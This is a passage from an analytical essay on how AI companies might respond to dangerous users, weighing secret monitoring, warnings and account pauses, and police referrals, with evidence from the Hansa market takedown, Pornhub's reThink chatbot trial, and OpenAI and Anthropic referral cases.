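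The Dutch police collected some data on 420,000 Hansa users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. By the time they spoke to WIRED in 2018, they had arrested a dozen of the top sellers, seized bitcoin then worth about $12 million and visited roughly 50 buyers at home to warn them. American and Dutch officials were still using the data to find buyers in February 2018, according to DEA (2018).

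In exchange, the police let about 27,000 illegal transactions go through. They banned only one product, the opioid fentanyl, and the team leader told KrebsOnSecurity that one of Hansa's own moderators had started the discussion about banning it. Undercover officers settled customers' disputes so efficiently that "the quality really went up," according to Gert Ras, the unit's head.

Ras said the sales "would have taken place anyway", on a different market. Most of them probably would have, given how quickly darknet trade usually recovers after a closure. But his argument doesn't apply to the extra purchases customers made because the police ran the market so well.

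It is less clear whether the operation reduced the drug trade. Van Wegberg and Verburgh traced 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next market leader, that July and August. At least 40 percent had come from AlphaBay and only 2 percent from Hansa, which the researchers saw as an early sign that the Dutch approach worked better than a simple closure. But AlphaBay reportedly had about 40,000 sellers, about 11 times as many as Hansa. If both groups had moved at the same rate, about eight of the 220 would have come from Hansa, whereas the researchers found four or five. Many others had no traceable history, and some may have been Hansa sellers using new names.

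The operation frightened people. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examined two Reddit forums about darknet markets. Posts rose from about 10,100 to 15,500 in the week the police role became public. An earlier campaign of police letters and visits to users had caused no such jump. But users who say they will quit may not.

The Dutch police could arrest sellers and knock on buyers' doors. An AI company that watched users for a month would run similar risks without those powers. It can only refuse requests, close accounts and tell others what it knows, so watching for a long time achieves little unless someone outside the company eventually acts on the information.

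### How to run a watch

How long to watch a user depends on how fast that user can do damage. Hackers may need only hours. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Someone with violent fantasies may take months to form a plan, or never form one, so a few days of watching would reveal little.

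The company also has to decide which of a suspect's requests the model should still answer. Answering everything would help him, but if the model suddenly refuses everything, he will probably realize that someone has noticed him and leave. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and answer the rest cautiously. That may be enough for a person who asks about both homework and rifles, but it works badly against hackers who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

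Reviewers' time is another limit. Suppose Anthropic had watched one in a thousand of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, each for 30 days. It would have been watching about 1,900 accounts at any time. At ten minutes per account per day, reading them would have taken about 40 eight-hour shifts every day. Watching one in a hundred would have taken about 400 shifts. Software would have to do most of the reading. Anthropic's investigators used Claude in a similar way to analyze the espionage data.

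Finally, staff need to know in advance what would make them act, because otherwise they can always wait for more evidence. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises outside developers to decide beforehand who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent ones and who can take action against a user. The same advice would suit a company that watches suspects. The rules below only illustrate how the choices might differ between users.

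| Suspected user | Length of watch | What the model may still answer | What ends the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | Hours | Nothing involving a real network | Staff find the linked accounts, or a break-in begins |
| Fraud ring | Days | General questions, but no messages to victims | Staff find the linked accounts, or a victim is about to pay |
| Propaganda team | Weeks | Translation and editing of harmless text | Staff know where the material appears, or it starts to spread |
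| Person with violent fantasies | Months | Everyday questions, but nothing about weapons, targets or avoiding the police | Signs of preparation, or a long period without further concern |

### Risk spread across conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that does some of this watching automatically. A user might reveal a wish to hurt someone in one chat and ask an ordinary-sounding question in another, so a specially trained model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious concern, and can then calm the person down, withhold details or suggest safer alternatives. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and hacking.

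In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the notes raised the rate of safe responses by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 52 percent improvement could mean going from 40 safe responses in 100 to 61, or from 60 to 91. OpenAI designed the tests around difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

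The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error would matter more if a reviewer used the note to decide whether to call the police than it does when the only result is a more cautious answer.

OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker, so a note that expired sooner would not have helped. A banned person who returns under a new account presumably starts without any notes, which means banning can remove the context that would have made ChatGPT more careful.

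### When companies share what they know

If companies warned each other about dangerous users, a person banned from one service could be banned from the next one too. The most developed arrangement is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023 to fight the sexual exploitation of children online. Companies share signals, such as an email address or username linked to abuse, and others check whether the same person uses their service.

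In 2024, these signals led companies to act against 102,082 accounts, beyond any action by the company that sent the signal, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The number fell to 31,504 in 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, although the 31 participants shared nearly a million signals that year, about as many as in all earlier years combined. The totals don't show whether fewer offenders were using several services or companies acted on a smaller share of the signals. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had recently begun taking part.

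AI companies also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This helps when attackers find a new way around safeguards, but recognizing a banned person on another service is a different task.

Lantern's approach would be difficult to extend to violence. A known abuse image is strong evidence wherever it turns up, but a violent conversation needs interpretation. A company told about another's ban would receive the verdict, perhaps without the chat behind it. If five companies automatically copied each other's bans, a novelist could lose all five services because of one reviewer's mistake. It would be safer for companies to treat each other's bans as a reason to look more closely. Even then, sharing would miss a person who used a different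 email address and phone number, or who ran a model at home.

### Objections to watching

A company that watches a suspect instead of banning him is knowingly serving him, which could make it complicit in any harm he does. Ras's defense of the Hansa sales is a possible reply, but it is weaker for a chatbot, which might give a suspect an idea or encouragement he would not have found elsewhere. The company can better answer the objection by withholding dangerous help and keeping the watch short.

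**Liability.** The longer a company watches someone, the more it knows, and a court may ask why it didn't act sooner. A ban doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account and still faces dozens of lawsuits, largely over what its staff already knew. But a company that had deliberately kept answering her questions would probably be in a worse position, so lawyers have reason to recommend an early ban even when watching would be safer for the public.

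Reviewers and software will overlook some threats. OpenAI missed the attacker's second account, and in one case in Anthropic's September report, a hacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Bans depend on the same detectors, but when a company misses a warning from someone it is watching, that person still has a capable assistant. Watching therefore suits cases where staff can read everything the person writes, and is a poor choice if the company only adds the account to a long list of watched accounts.

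Geist objects to monitoring because he thinks what people type into a chatbot is more like a search query or a private message than a public post. He would instead regulate what chatbots produce, through an enforceable duty to act responsibly that covers, for example, whether answers about self-harm are safe. He also wants companies to disclose how they deal with the police.

Companies already scan conversations for violations, so watching a few flagged accounts more closely changes nothing for most users. But most flagged people may be harmless, and they can't object to being watched in secret, whereas someone who is wrongly banned knows about it and can appeal. A company could reduce the intrusion by setting an end date, limiting which employees can read the chats, and telling the user afterward if it found nothing.

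Geist's distinction is also hard to apply strictly, because whether an answer is safe often depends on what the person typed earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries rely on those earlier messages. Software can use them without any employee reading the conversation, which protects privacy much better than human review. But if the software only makes ChatGPT's answers more careful, nobody else learns that the person may be dangerous.

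## Warnings, pauses and other friction

A company can tell a user immediately that it has noticed a problem and let him keep his account, instead of watching him in secret. It might show a warning, end the conversation or pause the account for a day. These are forms of friction, meaning measures that make harmful use slower, harder or more uncomfortable without permanently ending access.

### How friction could change behavior

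Suppose someone asks ChatGPT late at night to help him find sexual images of children. If the chatbot only refuses, he may rephrase the request and try again. A warning that fills the screen makes him stop and read, and the impulse may pass, as suicidal impulses often do when a barrier prevents an attempt. The warning also shows him that somebody can see what he typed, which matters to people who do things in private that they would be ashamed to do in front of others. He can also learn from it that the material is illegal, what will happen if he continues, and who could help him stop.

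Letting a user keep his account after a warning or pause gives him another reason to stop, because he could still lose it. Once the company bans him, it has little left to take away. The threat of losing an account matters more to someone with two years of chats and a paid subscription than to someone who opened a free account last week.

Companies can also use friction when the evidence is too weak for a ban. The company invideo AI tested OpenAI's new detector for images of child sexual abuse and said one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America. Some people in the other three-quarters of cases may have done nothing wrong, and a mistaken warning would harm them much less than a mistaken ban.

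### OpenAI's two schemes

OpenAI announced one friction scheme for violence on October 30, 2026, and another for child sexual abuse material on November 16.

| | Violence | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Signs that a user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone | An attempt to find abusive material |
| First response | ChatGPT ends the chat | ChatGPT shows a warning and removes the conversation |
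| Pause | Possible after several ended chats, for an unstated time | 24 hours, starting with the first warning |
| Help during a pause | Not specified | Specialist support stays available |
| Later steps | A ban if OpenAI decides the user broke its rules on violence | Longer restrictions, then closure of the account or a report to the authorities |

The October announcement also limits what ChatGPT tells anyone about past mass attacks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got his weapons, even if other websites do. A determined person can still find these details, but he has to search for them and piece them together.

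OpenAI has published no results for either scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI said the violence safeguards would begin rolling out within a few weeks but gave no dates for individual measures and no count of chats ended or accounts paused. The first figures may appear in the safety report OpenAI plans for early 2027. That report covers the second half of 2026, so it can include at most two months of the violence scheme. Because it is about preventing violence, it may leave out the warnings over child abuse.

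OpenAI also hasn't said what counts as fixation or how many ended chats lead to a pause. A vague threshold is harder to exploit, since users don't know how to stay just below it. But the prospect of a pause can't deter a user who doesn't know that one more violent chat will trigger it.

One scheme interrupts someone looking for abuse images with an explanation and a route to help. The other may simply end the conversation with someone who has been confiding violent thoughts, which could feel like rejection if he had told no one else. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention, so it may add more support.

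OpenAI had some research to draw on for the November scheme. Its advisers included Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who had led the evaluation of a similar scheme on Pornhub, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their sexual interest in children.

### The Pornhub trial

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched for words linked to child sexual abuse. In March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which told them the material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now. The chatbot used buttons and prewritten replies rather than generative AI. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation*. The list includes unambiguous terms such as "child porn", but also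 terms such as "young teen" that people use to search for legal pornography.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Pornhub searches triggered the warning in July of three successive years. In July 2021, when Pornhub showed only the warning, about 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot running, 80 did. In July 2023, when the organizers switched the chatbot off for four weeks, about 88 did.

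The rise in the third July suggests that the chatbot had helped reduce searches. Searches might have fallen between 2021 and 2022 for many reasons, but few of them would have reversed just when the chatbot disappeared. On these figures, the chatbot's own effect was modest, at about 8 percent fewer flagged searches than with the warning alone.

Other details weaken the evidence that the chatbot worked. The organizers changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before they switched the chatbot off, so the third July differed from the second in more than one way. When the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share of flagged searches was not measurably different from its level before the chatbot existed. That comparison rests on only four weeks of data, but an effective chatbot should have pushed the share back down.

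The trial also can't show how much the original warning achieved, because the data begin in July 2021, five months after the warning appeared. Aylo constantly updates its list of banned terms, and those updates could also raise or lower the count without any change in what people wanted.

The WIRED headline *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* overstates the evidence. Pornhub displayed about 4.4 million warnings, often to the same people more than once, and nobody knows how many people stopped searching because of them.

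Few people took up the offer of help. Users asked the chatbot for more information or for Stop It Now's services 1,656 times, or once for every 1,300 to 1,700 times it appeared, depending on which partner's count is right. They clicked through to the charity's website 490 times. The charity identified 46 people who had contacted its helpline after seeing the chatbot or the warning, though others may have done so without mentioning it. The service is small, however, and the chatbot supplied roughly a fifth of new visitors to its website.

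Practical problems probably kept the numbers down. People used the chatbot most at around 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and at 5 p.m. on Fridays, and it didn't open at weekends. The specialist support that OpenAI promises during a pause will be much more useful if someone answers at night. The prewritten chatbot also worked badly when people typed instead of pressing buttons. About half of the typed conversations in the sample that the researchers read went wrong in some way.

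Interest in the chatbot faded too, most sharply after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that the same people kept seeing the same message and stopped paying attention. They recommend changing its wording and appearance from time to time.

According to the helpline's notes, several callers panicked after a single warning, afraid that they were on a watch list or would go to jail, and some said they would never look at pornography again. Losing their sense of anonymity clearly affected them. Others were annoyed and wanted the charity's staff to remove the warning so they could carry on. Warnings can also frighten people who typed an ambiguous word or made a mistake.

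### Randomized experiments

Prichard and several of the same colleagues avoided some of the Pornhub trial's problems by choosing at random who got a warning. They used a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography, which features young-looking adults. Visitors who saw a warning when they tried to enter were less likely to continue than visitors who saw none. Random assignment makes it much safer to conclude that the warning caused the difference. But these people were looking for legal material, so the result may not apply to people with a settled interest in abuse images.

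Yildirim and colleagues sent warnings to Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had suspended. The messages said that they could lose their own accounts if they continued. This is one of the most direct tests of whether people will behave better to protect an account. Those who got the warnings used less hateful language, but only for about a week.

Twitter also tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider before they posted a reply that its software had classified as offensive. Some edited or deleted the reply, and users who saw the prompts posted slightly fewer offensive tweets than a control group. A chatbot could show a similar prompt before it accepts a violent message. The prompt might work less well there because a chatbot user, unlike someone posting a tweet, has no audience they may want to avoid offending.

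None of these studies could follow people to other services. The Twitter experiments tracked the same users over time, but only on Twitter. The researchers in the decoy experiments controlled what looked to visitors like several separate websites, so they could see whether someone took the next step, but not what he did after leaving. The Pornhub evaluation couldn't even connect individual warnings to individual helpline calls, because Aylo and the charities held separate anonymous data.

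### Repeated warnings and stronger penalties

Under graduated penalties, someone who ignores a warning gets a stronger response next time. The Pornhub data show how quickly the number of people falls at each step. The table covers May 2022 to April 2023 and is calculated from the number of warnings in each session. A session is the history a website keeps for one browser using a cookie, and can last from a few minutes to several months.

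| Warnings received | Sessions that got this far | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |
| 7 | 5,626 | 61% |

In 82 percent of these sessions, the user never triggered a second warning. Some people would have typed a banned term only once anyway, so the warning didn't cause all of them to stop. The share of people who tried again is also higher than the remaining 18 percent, because most sessions lasted less than a day and anyone who came back later in a private browser window counted as a new user.

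The share of people who tried again rose with each warning, probably because the less determined had already stopped. Those who remained may also have got used to the message. Either way, a fifth or sixth identical warning achieves little, and a company would do better to respond differently by then.

Waiting to cut off access also spares many people. A cutoff at the first banned term would have ended nearly 2.2 million Pornhub sessions. A cutoff at the third would have ended about 115,000, or 5 percent as many, and one at the seventh fewer than 6,000. Some of the people spared would have been offenders, but many would have typed an ambiguous phrase once.

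How many chances a company can safely give a user depends on what he can get from each one. If ChatGPT reliably refuses to help someone find abuse images, a second attempt gains him nothing. But a person asking how to make a poison might get a useful answer on his third attempt, so it would be reckless to allow him seven. In violent conversations, an extra chance is dangerous because the chatbot may encourage the user before it ends the chat.

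OpenAI's November scheme is harsher than Pornhub's because even the first warning comes with a 24-hour pause. Pornhub didn't pause anyone's access, and people can use the site without an account. The reThink trial therefore tested an interruption, a message and an offer of help, but not whether a pause works or whether people will change their behavior to keep an account they value. The Twitter warnings are better evidence on whether people will change to keep an account, but those users stood to lose followers and a public profile, which a chatbot account doesn't provide.

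### Who is likely to stop

Friction should work best on people who are early in a pattern of behavior, act on impulse or feel ashamed. Many new users of child abuse images had no earlier sexual attraction to children, according to research that Scanlan and colleagues cite. Someone drifting toward such images may still be willing to turn back, and a warning reaches him long before the police would. In its guidance for other developers, OpenAI recommends warning people who try to find such images.

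Violence is less straightforward, because not everyone who thinks about it is ashamed. An angry teenager might be embarrassed when ChatGPT ends a chat about hurting a classmate, but a person who believes his victims deserve to die may not be, and he already knows that killing them is illegal. Ending the chat could still help by cutting off the chatbot's encouragement, at least until he starts another chat. If he keeps returning to the subject, the record of ended chats could also lead a reviewer to look more closely.

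Organized groups have little reason to care about a warning or a short pause. A propaganda team still has to complete its assignment after a warning, and a reseller with 20,000 accounts will hardly notice if one is paused for a day. A warning to one member of a fraud ring would also tip off the others, just as a ban would.

### Do warnings teach people to hide?

A warned user may stop, learn to choose his words more carefully, or take his request to another service. These outcomes are hard to tell apart in the Pornhub figures, because a search that avoids every banned term triggers no warning. A person who learns a new code word therefore looks the same as one who has given up.

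Some of the data suggest that people stayed on the site. In about 797,000 sessions, or 37 percent of those with a warning, the first action was a banned search. The users in these sessions made 80 percent fewer searches than the others but opened a similar number of videos. Scanlan and colleagues infer that they went on to watch legal pornography. They may also have found the search box useless and browsed by category to look for abuse images. Even if they watched legal videos, they could have looked for abuse images somewhere else afterward. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have concluded only that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted.

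OpenAI can see more than Pornhub could because an account stays the same across devices, so the company can check whether a warned user tries again a month later. It can't follow that user to an account it doesn't recognize or to another model.

The risk that a warning teaches people to hide is a poor reason to ban them instead, because a ban also tells them that the company is monitoring them, and it removes their reason to stay. But the risk is a real disadvantage compared with secret monitoring. Suppose the company warns ten dangerous users. The warning stops four of them and drives two into hiding, while the other four carry on where the company can see them. Under secret monitoring, all ten stay visible. If someone inside or outside the company stops a share *v* of the dangerous users who remain visible, the warning prevents 4 + 4*v* cases of harm and secret monitoring prevents 10*v*.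 The warning prevents more harm if *v* is below two thirds.

The result changes when users are more committed. If the warning stops only one of the ten and drives four into hiding, it prevents 1 + 5*v* cases, and secret monitoring does better once *v* is above one fifth. These numbers are invented, but they suggest warning people early, when many might still stop, and deciding what to do about a suspected plan before the user learns that anyone has noticed it. OpenAI's violence scheme could make the latter difficult because ChatGPT ends the chats automatically, so a person with a serious plan may learn that he has been noticed before a reviewer reads what he wrote.

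## Referral to police, family or support services

Bans, secret monitoring and warnings involve only the company and the user. A referral brings in an outsider who can do things the company can't, such as taking away a gun or driving someone to a hospital.

### Who can be told

| Route | What can trigger it | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | At OpenAI, a credible and imminent risk to others | Visit, investigate, arrest | Officers may frighten a harmless person or fail to act on a real threat |
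| Parent | A teenager's acute distress, or a ban for violence | Talk to the teenager, lock up guns, find treatment | The accounts must be linked, and home may be part of the problem |
| Trusted contact | Signs that an adult user needs support | Check on the person | The user can choose not to name anyone |
| Crisis line | Talk of suicide or of hurting someone | Listen and help the person through the next few hours | The user has to make contact |
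| Service for people drawn to extremism | Interest in a violent movement | Offer mentoring or treatment for months | Taking part is often voluntary |
| Child-protection clearinghouse | Sexual images of children | Pass the report to police | A huge number of reports |

OpenAI introduced parental controls in fall 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them by email, text message or push notification if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alerts it added in July 2026 for bans for violence also require linked accounts, and it is working on alerts for pauses, according to Constantin.

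A parent can sometimes do more than the police to prevent a shooting. In a 2019 US Secret Service study of school attacks, about three quarters of the attackers who used guns had got them from the home of a parent or another close relative. But a teenager can avoid parental alerts by opening a second account that isn't linked to anyone else's.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature, which lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify if the user seems to need support. The feature suits people who are afraid of what they might do, but someone set on an attack has little reason to sign up.

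OpenAI treats danger to others and danger to oneself differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. But the two dangers often overlap. Mother Jones describes suicidal feelings as a core factor in many mass shootings, so a user who seems only suicidal to a reviewer may also be planning to kill others.

### How a threshold works

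OpenAI's threshold for calling the police is a risk that is both credible, meaning the user might really cause harm, and imminent, meaning the harm could happen soon. OpenAI has loosened this threshold since it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

If a company accepts weaker evidence that a threat is credible, it will report more novelists and people making bad jokes. It will report more people who are months away from acting if it also accepts threats that are less imminent. That leaves more time to help them, but they may not have committed a crime, and police may have no legal grounds to do more than talk to them.

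Even careful reviewers will mostly refer harmless people if few enough users are planning violence. Most automated flags can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning violence, and reviewers refer 90 of them along with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Police then receive about 10,000 mistaken referrals, and only about 1 in 110 of all referrals is for someone planning violence.

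The table compares this process with two stricter ones. All the numbers are invented.

| What the company requires | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talk of violence | 90 | 10,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| Signs of a plan | 60 | 500 | About 1 in 9 |
| A plan with a target and a date | 20 | 20 | 1 in 2 |

As the threshold falls, the number of harmless people police visit for each extra planner caught rises steeply. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one catches 40 more planners and sends police to another 480 harmless people, or 12 for each extra planner. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest catches another 30 planners and sends police to more than 300 additional harmless people for each.

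If two officers spend two hours on each referral, the loosest rule would take about 40,000 hours of police time a year, or about 25 full-time officers. A large country could spare that many. But a two-hour visit may not reveal whether someone is dangerous, and a proper investigation taking 40 hours of officer time would require ten times as many officers. Officers would also be under strong pressure to cut corners, because those who had found nothing in their last hundred cases would expect to find nothing in the next one.

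Not everyone who plans violence goes through with it. If one planner in ten would attack, police would find nine future attackers along with the 10,000 people referred by mistake. Whether that is worth it depends on how many of the nine the police would stop and how badly they would treat the other people they visited.

Most people visited in error may just have an embarrassing conversation. The visit can be much worse for someone who is psychotic or suicidal when armed officers arrive, or whose neighbors or employer find out. A malicious person could also type threats into somebody else's unlocked account, which would be a new form of swatting. A company can reduce these harms by sending uncertain cases to clinicians or a team that includes them, and calling the police only when someone may need to be stopped by force.

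### What the companies' figures leave out

In April 2026, Mother Jones put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 800 million. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter, a rate of about one a year for every million users, whereas the loosest rule in the table would produce about 1,000 for every million. OpenAI seems to be far more selective than that rule, though nobody outside the company can tell how many real planners it misses.

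OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also didn't say how many people it banned for violence without referring them. If it banned 400 people for violence in total, it referred about half of them, but if it banned 40,000, it referred about one in 200.

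OpenAI made 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many a month as its police referrals for violence. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and an illegal image is easier to identify than a sincere threat, so the ratio doesn't show how many more users seek such material than plan attacks. OpenAI may also file several reports about the same user or image, so the total isn't a count of people. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children passes the reports to police, but OpenAI's total doesn't show how many led to an investigation.

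Police also send OpenAI emergency requests when they think someone's life is in danger. They made 28 in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten. The company counts these requests separately from the cases it reports on its own initiative.

Some conversations may never reach a reviewer, for two reasons. First, OpenAI has over 9 million users on business plans, whose terms largely keep it from looking at their chats. A threat assessment specialist described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots to Mother Jones, and most concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces. Second, reviewers have too little time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. Lowering the threshold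 for referral won't help with conversations that nobody reads in time.

Anthropic's record is even harder to assess. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two police referrals that became public in 2026, about six weeks apart. Brinsa found no published account of who at the company decides on referrals, how fast, or by what threshold. Anthropic's total could be far higher than two, so OpenAI's total of over 200 doesn't show that OpenAI has more dangerous users or reports them more readily.

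### Cases that began with a company's tip

The best-documented case involves Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a recent breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of an American newspaper report.

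The officers could then compare the messages with what was happening outside the chat. They visited the woman, who described Zhou as jealous and controlling and had kept screenshots of his harassment. She said he was still contacting her from app-generated phone numbers. By then he was also threatening her family. Officers arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison.

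The tip probably made the woman safer, but it is uncertain whether it prevented a murder. Zhou had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he wrote this in March. If so, his deadline had passed before the local police saw the message. His lawyer said that his claim to have bought three kinds of gun was false. But stalkers can kill without guns and after a deadline has passed, and the officer who read the messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning.

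The delay also shows that a report of an "imminent" threat can wait at one agency after another. A tip in a Brazilian case took a similar route, from OpenAI to the FBI to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He was held for 54 days, and a court then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI chose this case to show that its referrals work, so it is weak evidence of how the other 200 or so referrals turned out.

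Anthropic's two known cases are more ambiguous. On a Friday in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him.

In the second case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she said she had used Claude like a diary. The referral may have saved lives if she meant the threat, but if she was only using Claude as a diary, it led to her prosecution for private thoughts. The arrest doesn't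 show which is true, so a company that measures success by arrests would count the referral as a success either way.

### Whether outside help prevents violence

An AI company knows only what a user types, while threat assessment teams gather information from relatives, schools, employers and earlier police contacts. The teams, which usually combine police officers and mental-health specialists, then decide how to make an attack less likely. They might arrange treatment, remove weapons or warn a possible victim.

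The strongest evidence comes from schools. In a 2012 trial, Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia randomly chose which of 40 schools would receive training in threat assessment. Students who made threats in the trained schools were about four times as likely as those in the other schools to get counseling, and about a third as likely to get a long suspension. School attacks are so rare that the trial was too small to show whether the training prevented any.

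Britain has a joint police and health service for people fixated on public figures. A study by two of its psychiatrists, David James and Frank Farnham, found that these people made fewer worrying approaches and had less contact with police after the service intervened. But the service tends to take people on when their behavior is at its worst, so some would have calmed down anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

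The US Secret Service studied 67 failed school attack plots and found in 2021 that many came to light because classmates reported what they had seen or heard. This is encouraging for referral in general, but someone who knows the plotter can supply context that a chat log lacks. The study also left out tips that led nowhere and tips that police ignored before an attack.

The evidence on programs that steer people away from extremism is weaker. A 2024 review by James Lewis, Sarah Marsden and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles research on social policy, found hardly any studies that could show whether this one-to-one support works. The programs also turn down most of the people referred to them. Prevent, the British scheme, received 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024 and took 512 people, or 7 percent, into its support program. The referrals came from teachers,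 police officers and others, most of whom had met the person they referred.

Prevent also received three referrals from schools about Axel Rudakubana between 2019 and 2021. Prevent staff closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Many people who talk to a chatbot about violence will likewise be obsessed with killing but not committed to a cause. A company can refer such a person promptly and still find that no service considers him its responsibility.

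### What happened when therapists had to warn

Referral could also do harm by discouraging people from speaking openly. The closest precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens, and many other states adopted a version of the rule.

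In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that required therapists to give warnings with changes elsewhere. He estimated that the requirement increased homicides by 5 percent. He suggested that patients who know a therapist may report them might hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists who fear being sued might avoid dangerous patients.

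The estimate seems too large to be explained by therapy alone. Jeffrey Swanson, a psychiatry researcher at Duke University, estimates that mental illness accounts for only about 4 percent of violence in the United States. If patients affected by the rule commit 5 of every 100 homicides, their homicides would have to double to raise the total by 5 percent. Some killers who never saw a therapist might have seen one without the rule. Including them would make the affected group larger, but probably not large enough to make the full estimate plausible.

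Edwards's comparison also can't separate the effect of a new rule from a local rise in murders at the same time. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was driving up murders much more in some places than in others. Economists have since shown that comparing places that adopt a policy at different times can mislead if the policy's effect grows or shrinks over the years. The legal categories are also unclear, because some states passed their statutes to limit a duty that courts had already created.

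The study is therefore suggestive at best on whether people stop disclosing. It counts homicides and has no record of what patients told their therapists, so a real increase in homicides could have come entirely from therapists turning people away.

Fear of being reported also affects patients and chatbot users differently. A patient who stops talking loses treatment that might have prevented a killing. If someone planning an attack stops telling ChatGPT about it, the company loses a warning that it would not have acted on without referral. Suppose 100 attackers would confide in a chatbot, and police could stop half of those reported to them. If fear of being reported silences 20, referral still prevents 40 attacks by the remaining 80, compared with none if nobody were reported. Referral can make things worse overall only if the conversations it discourages were doing some good, for instance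 by leading a frightened person to a helpline. That is more likely for people troubled by their thoughts than for people with a settled plan, so a company has good reason to tell users clearly that confessing a violent thought won't by itself bring the police.

Edwards's second explanation may apply more directly to AI companies. Therapists have a reason to avoid hearing things that could make them liable. A company facing the same risk might ban anyone who mentions violence before a reviewer has learned much about them, or sell more plans under which it promises not to review users' conversations.

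### The law in the United States and Canada

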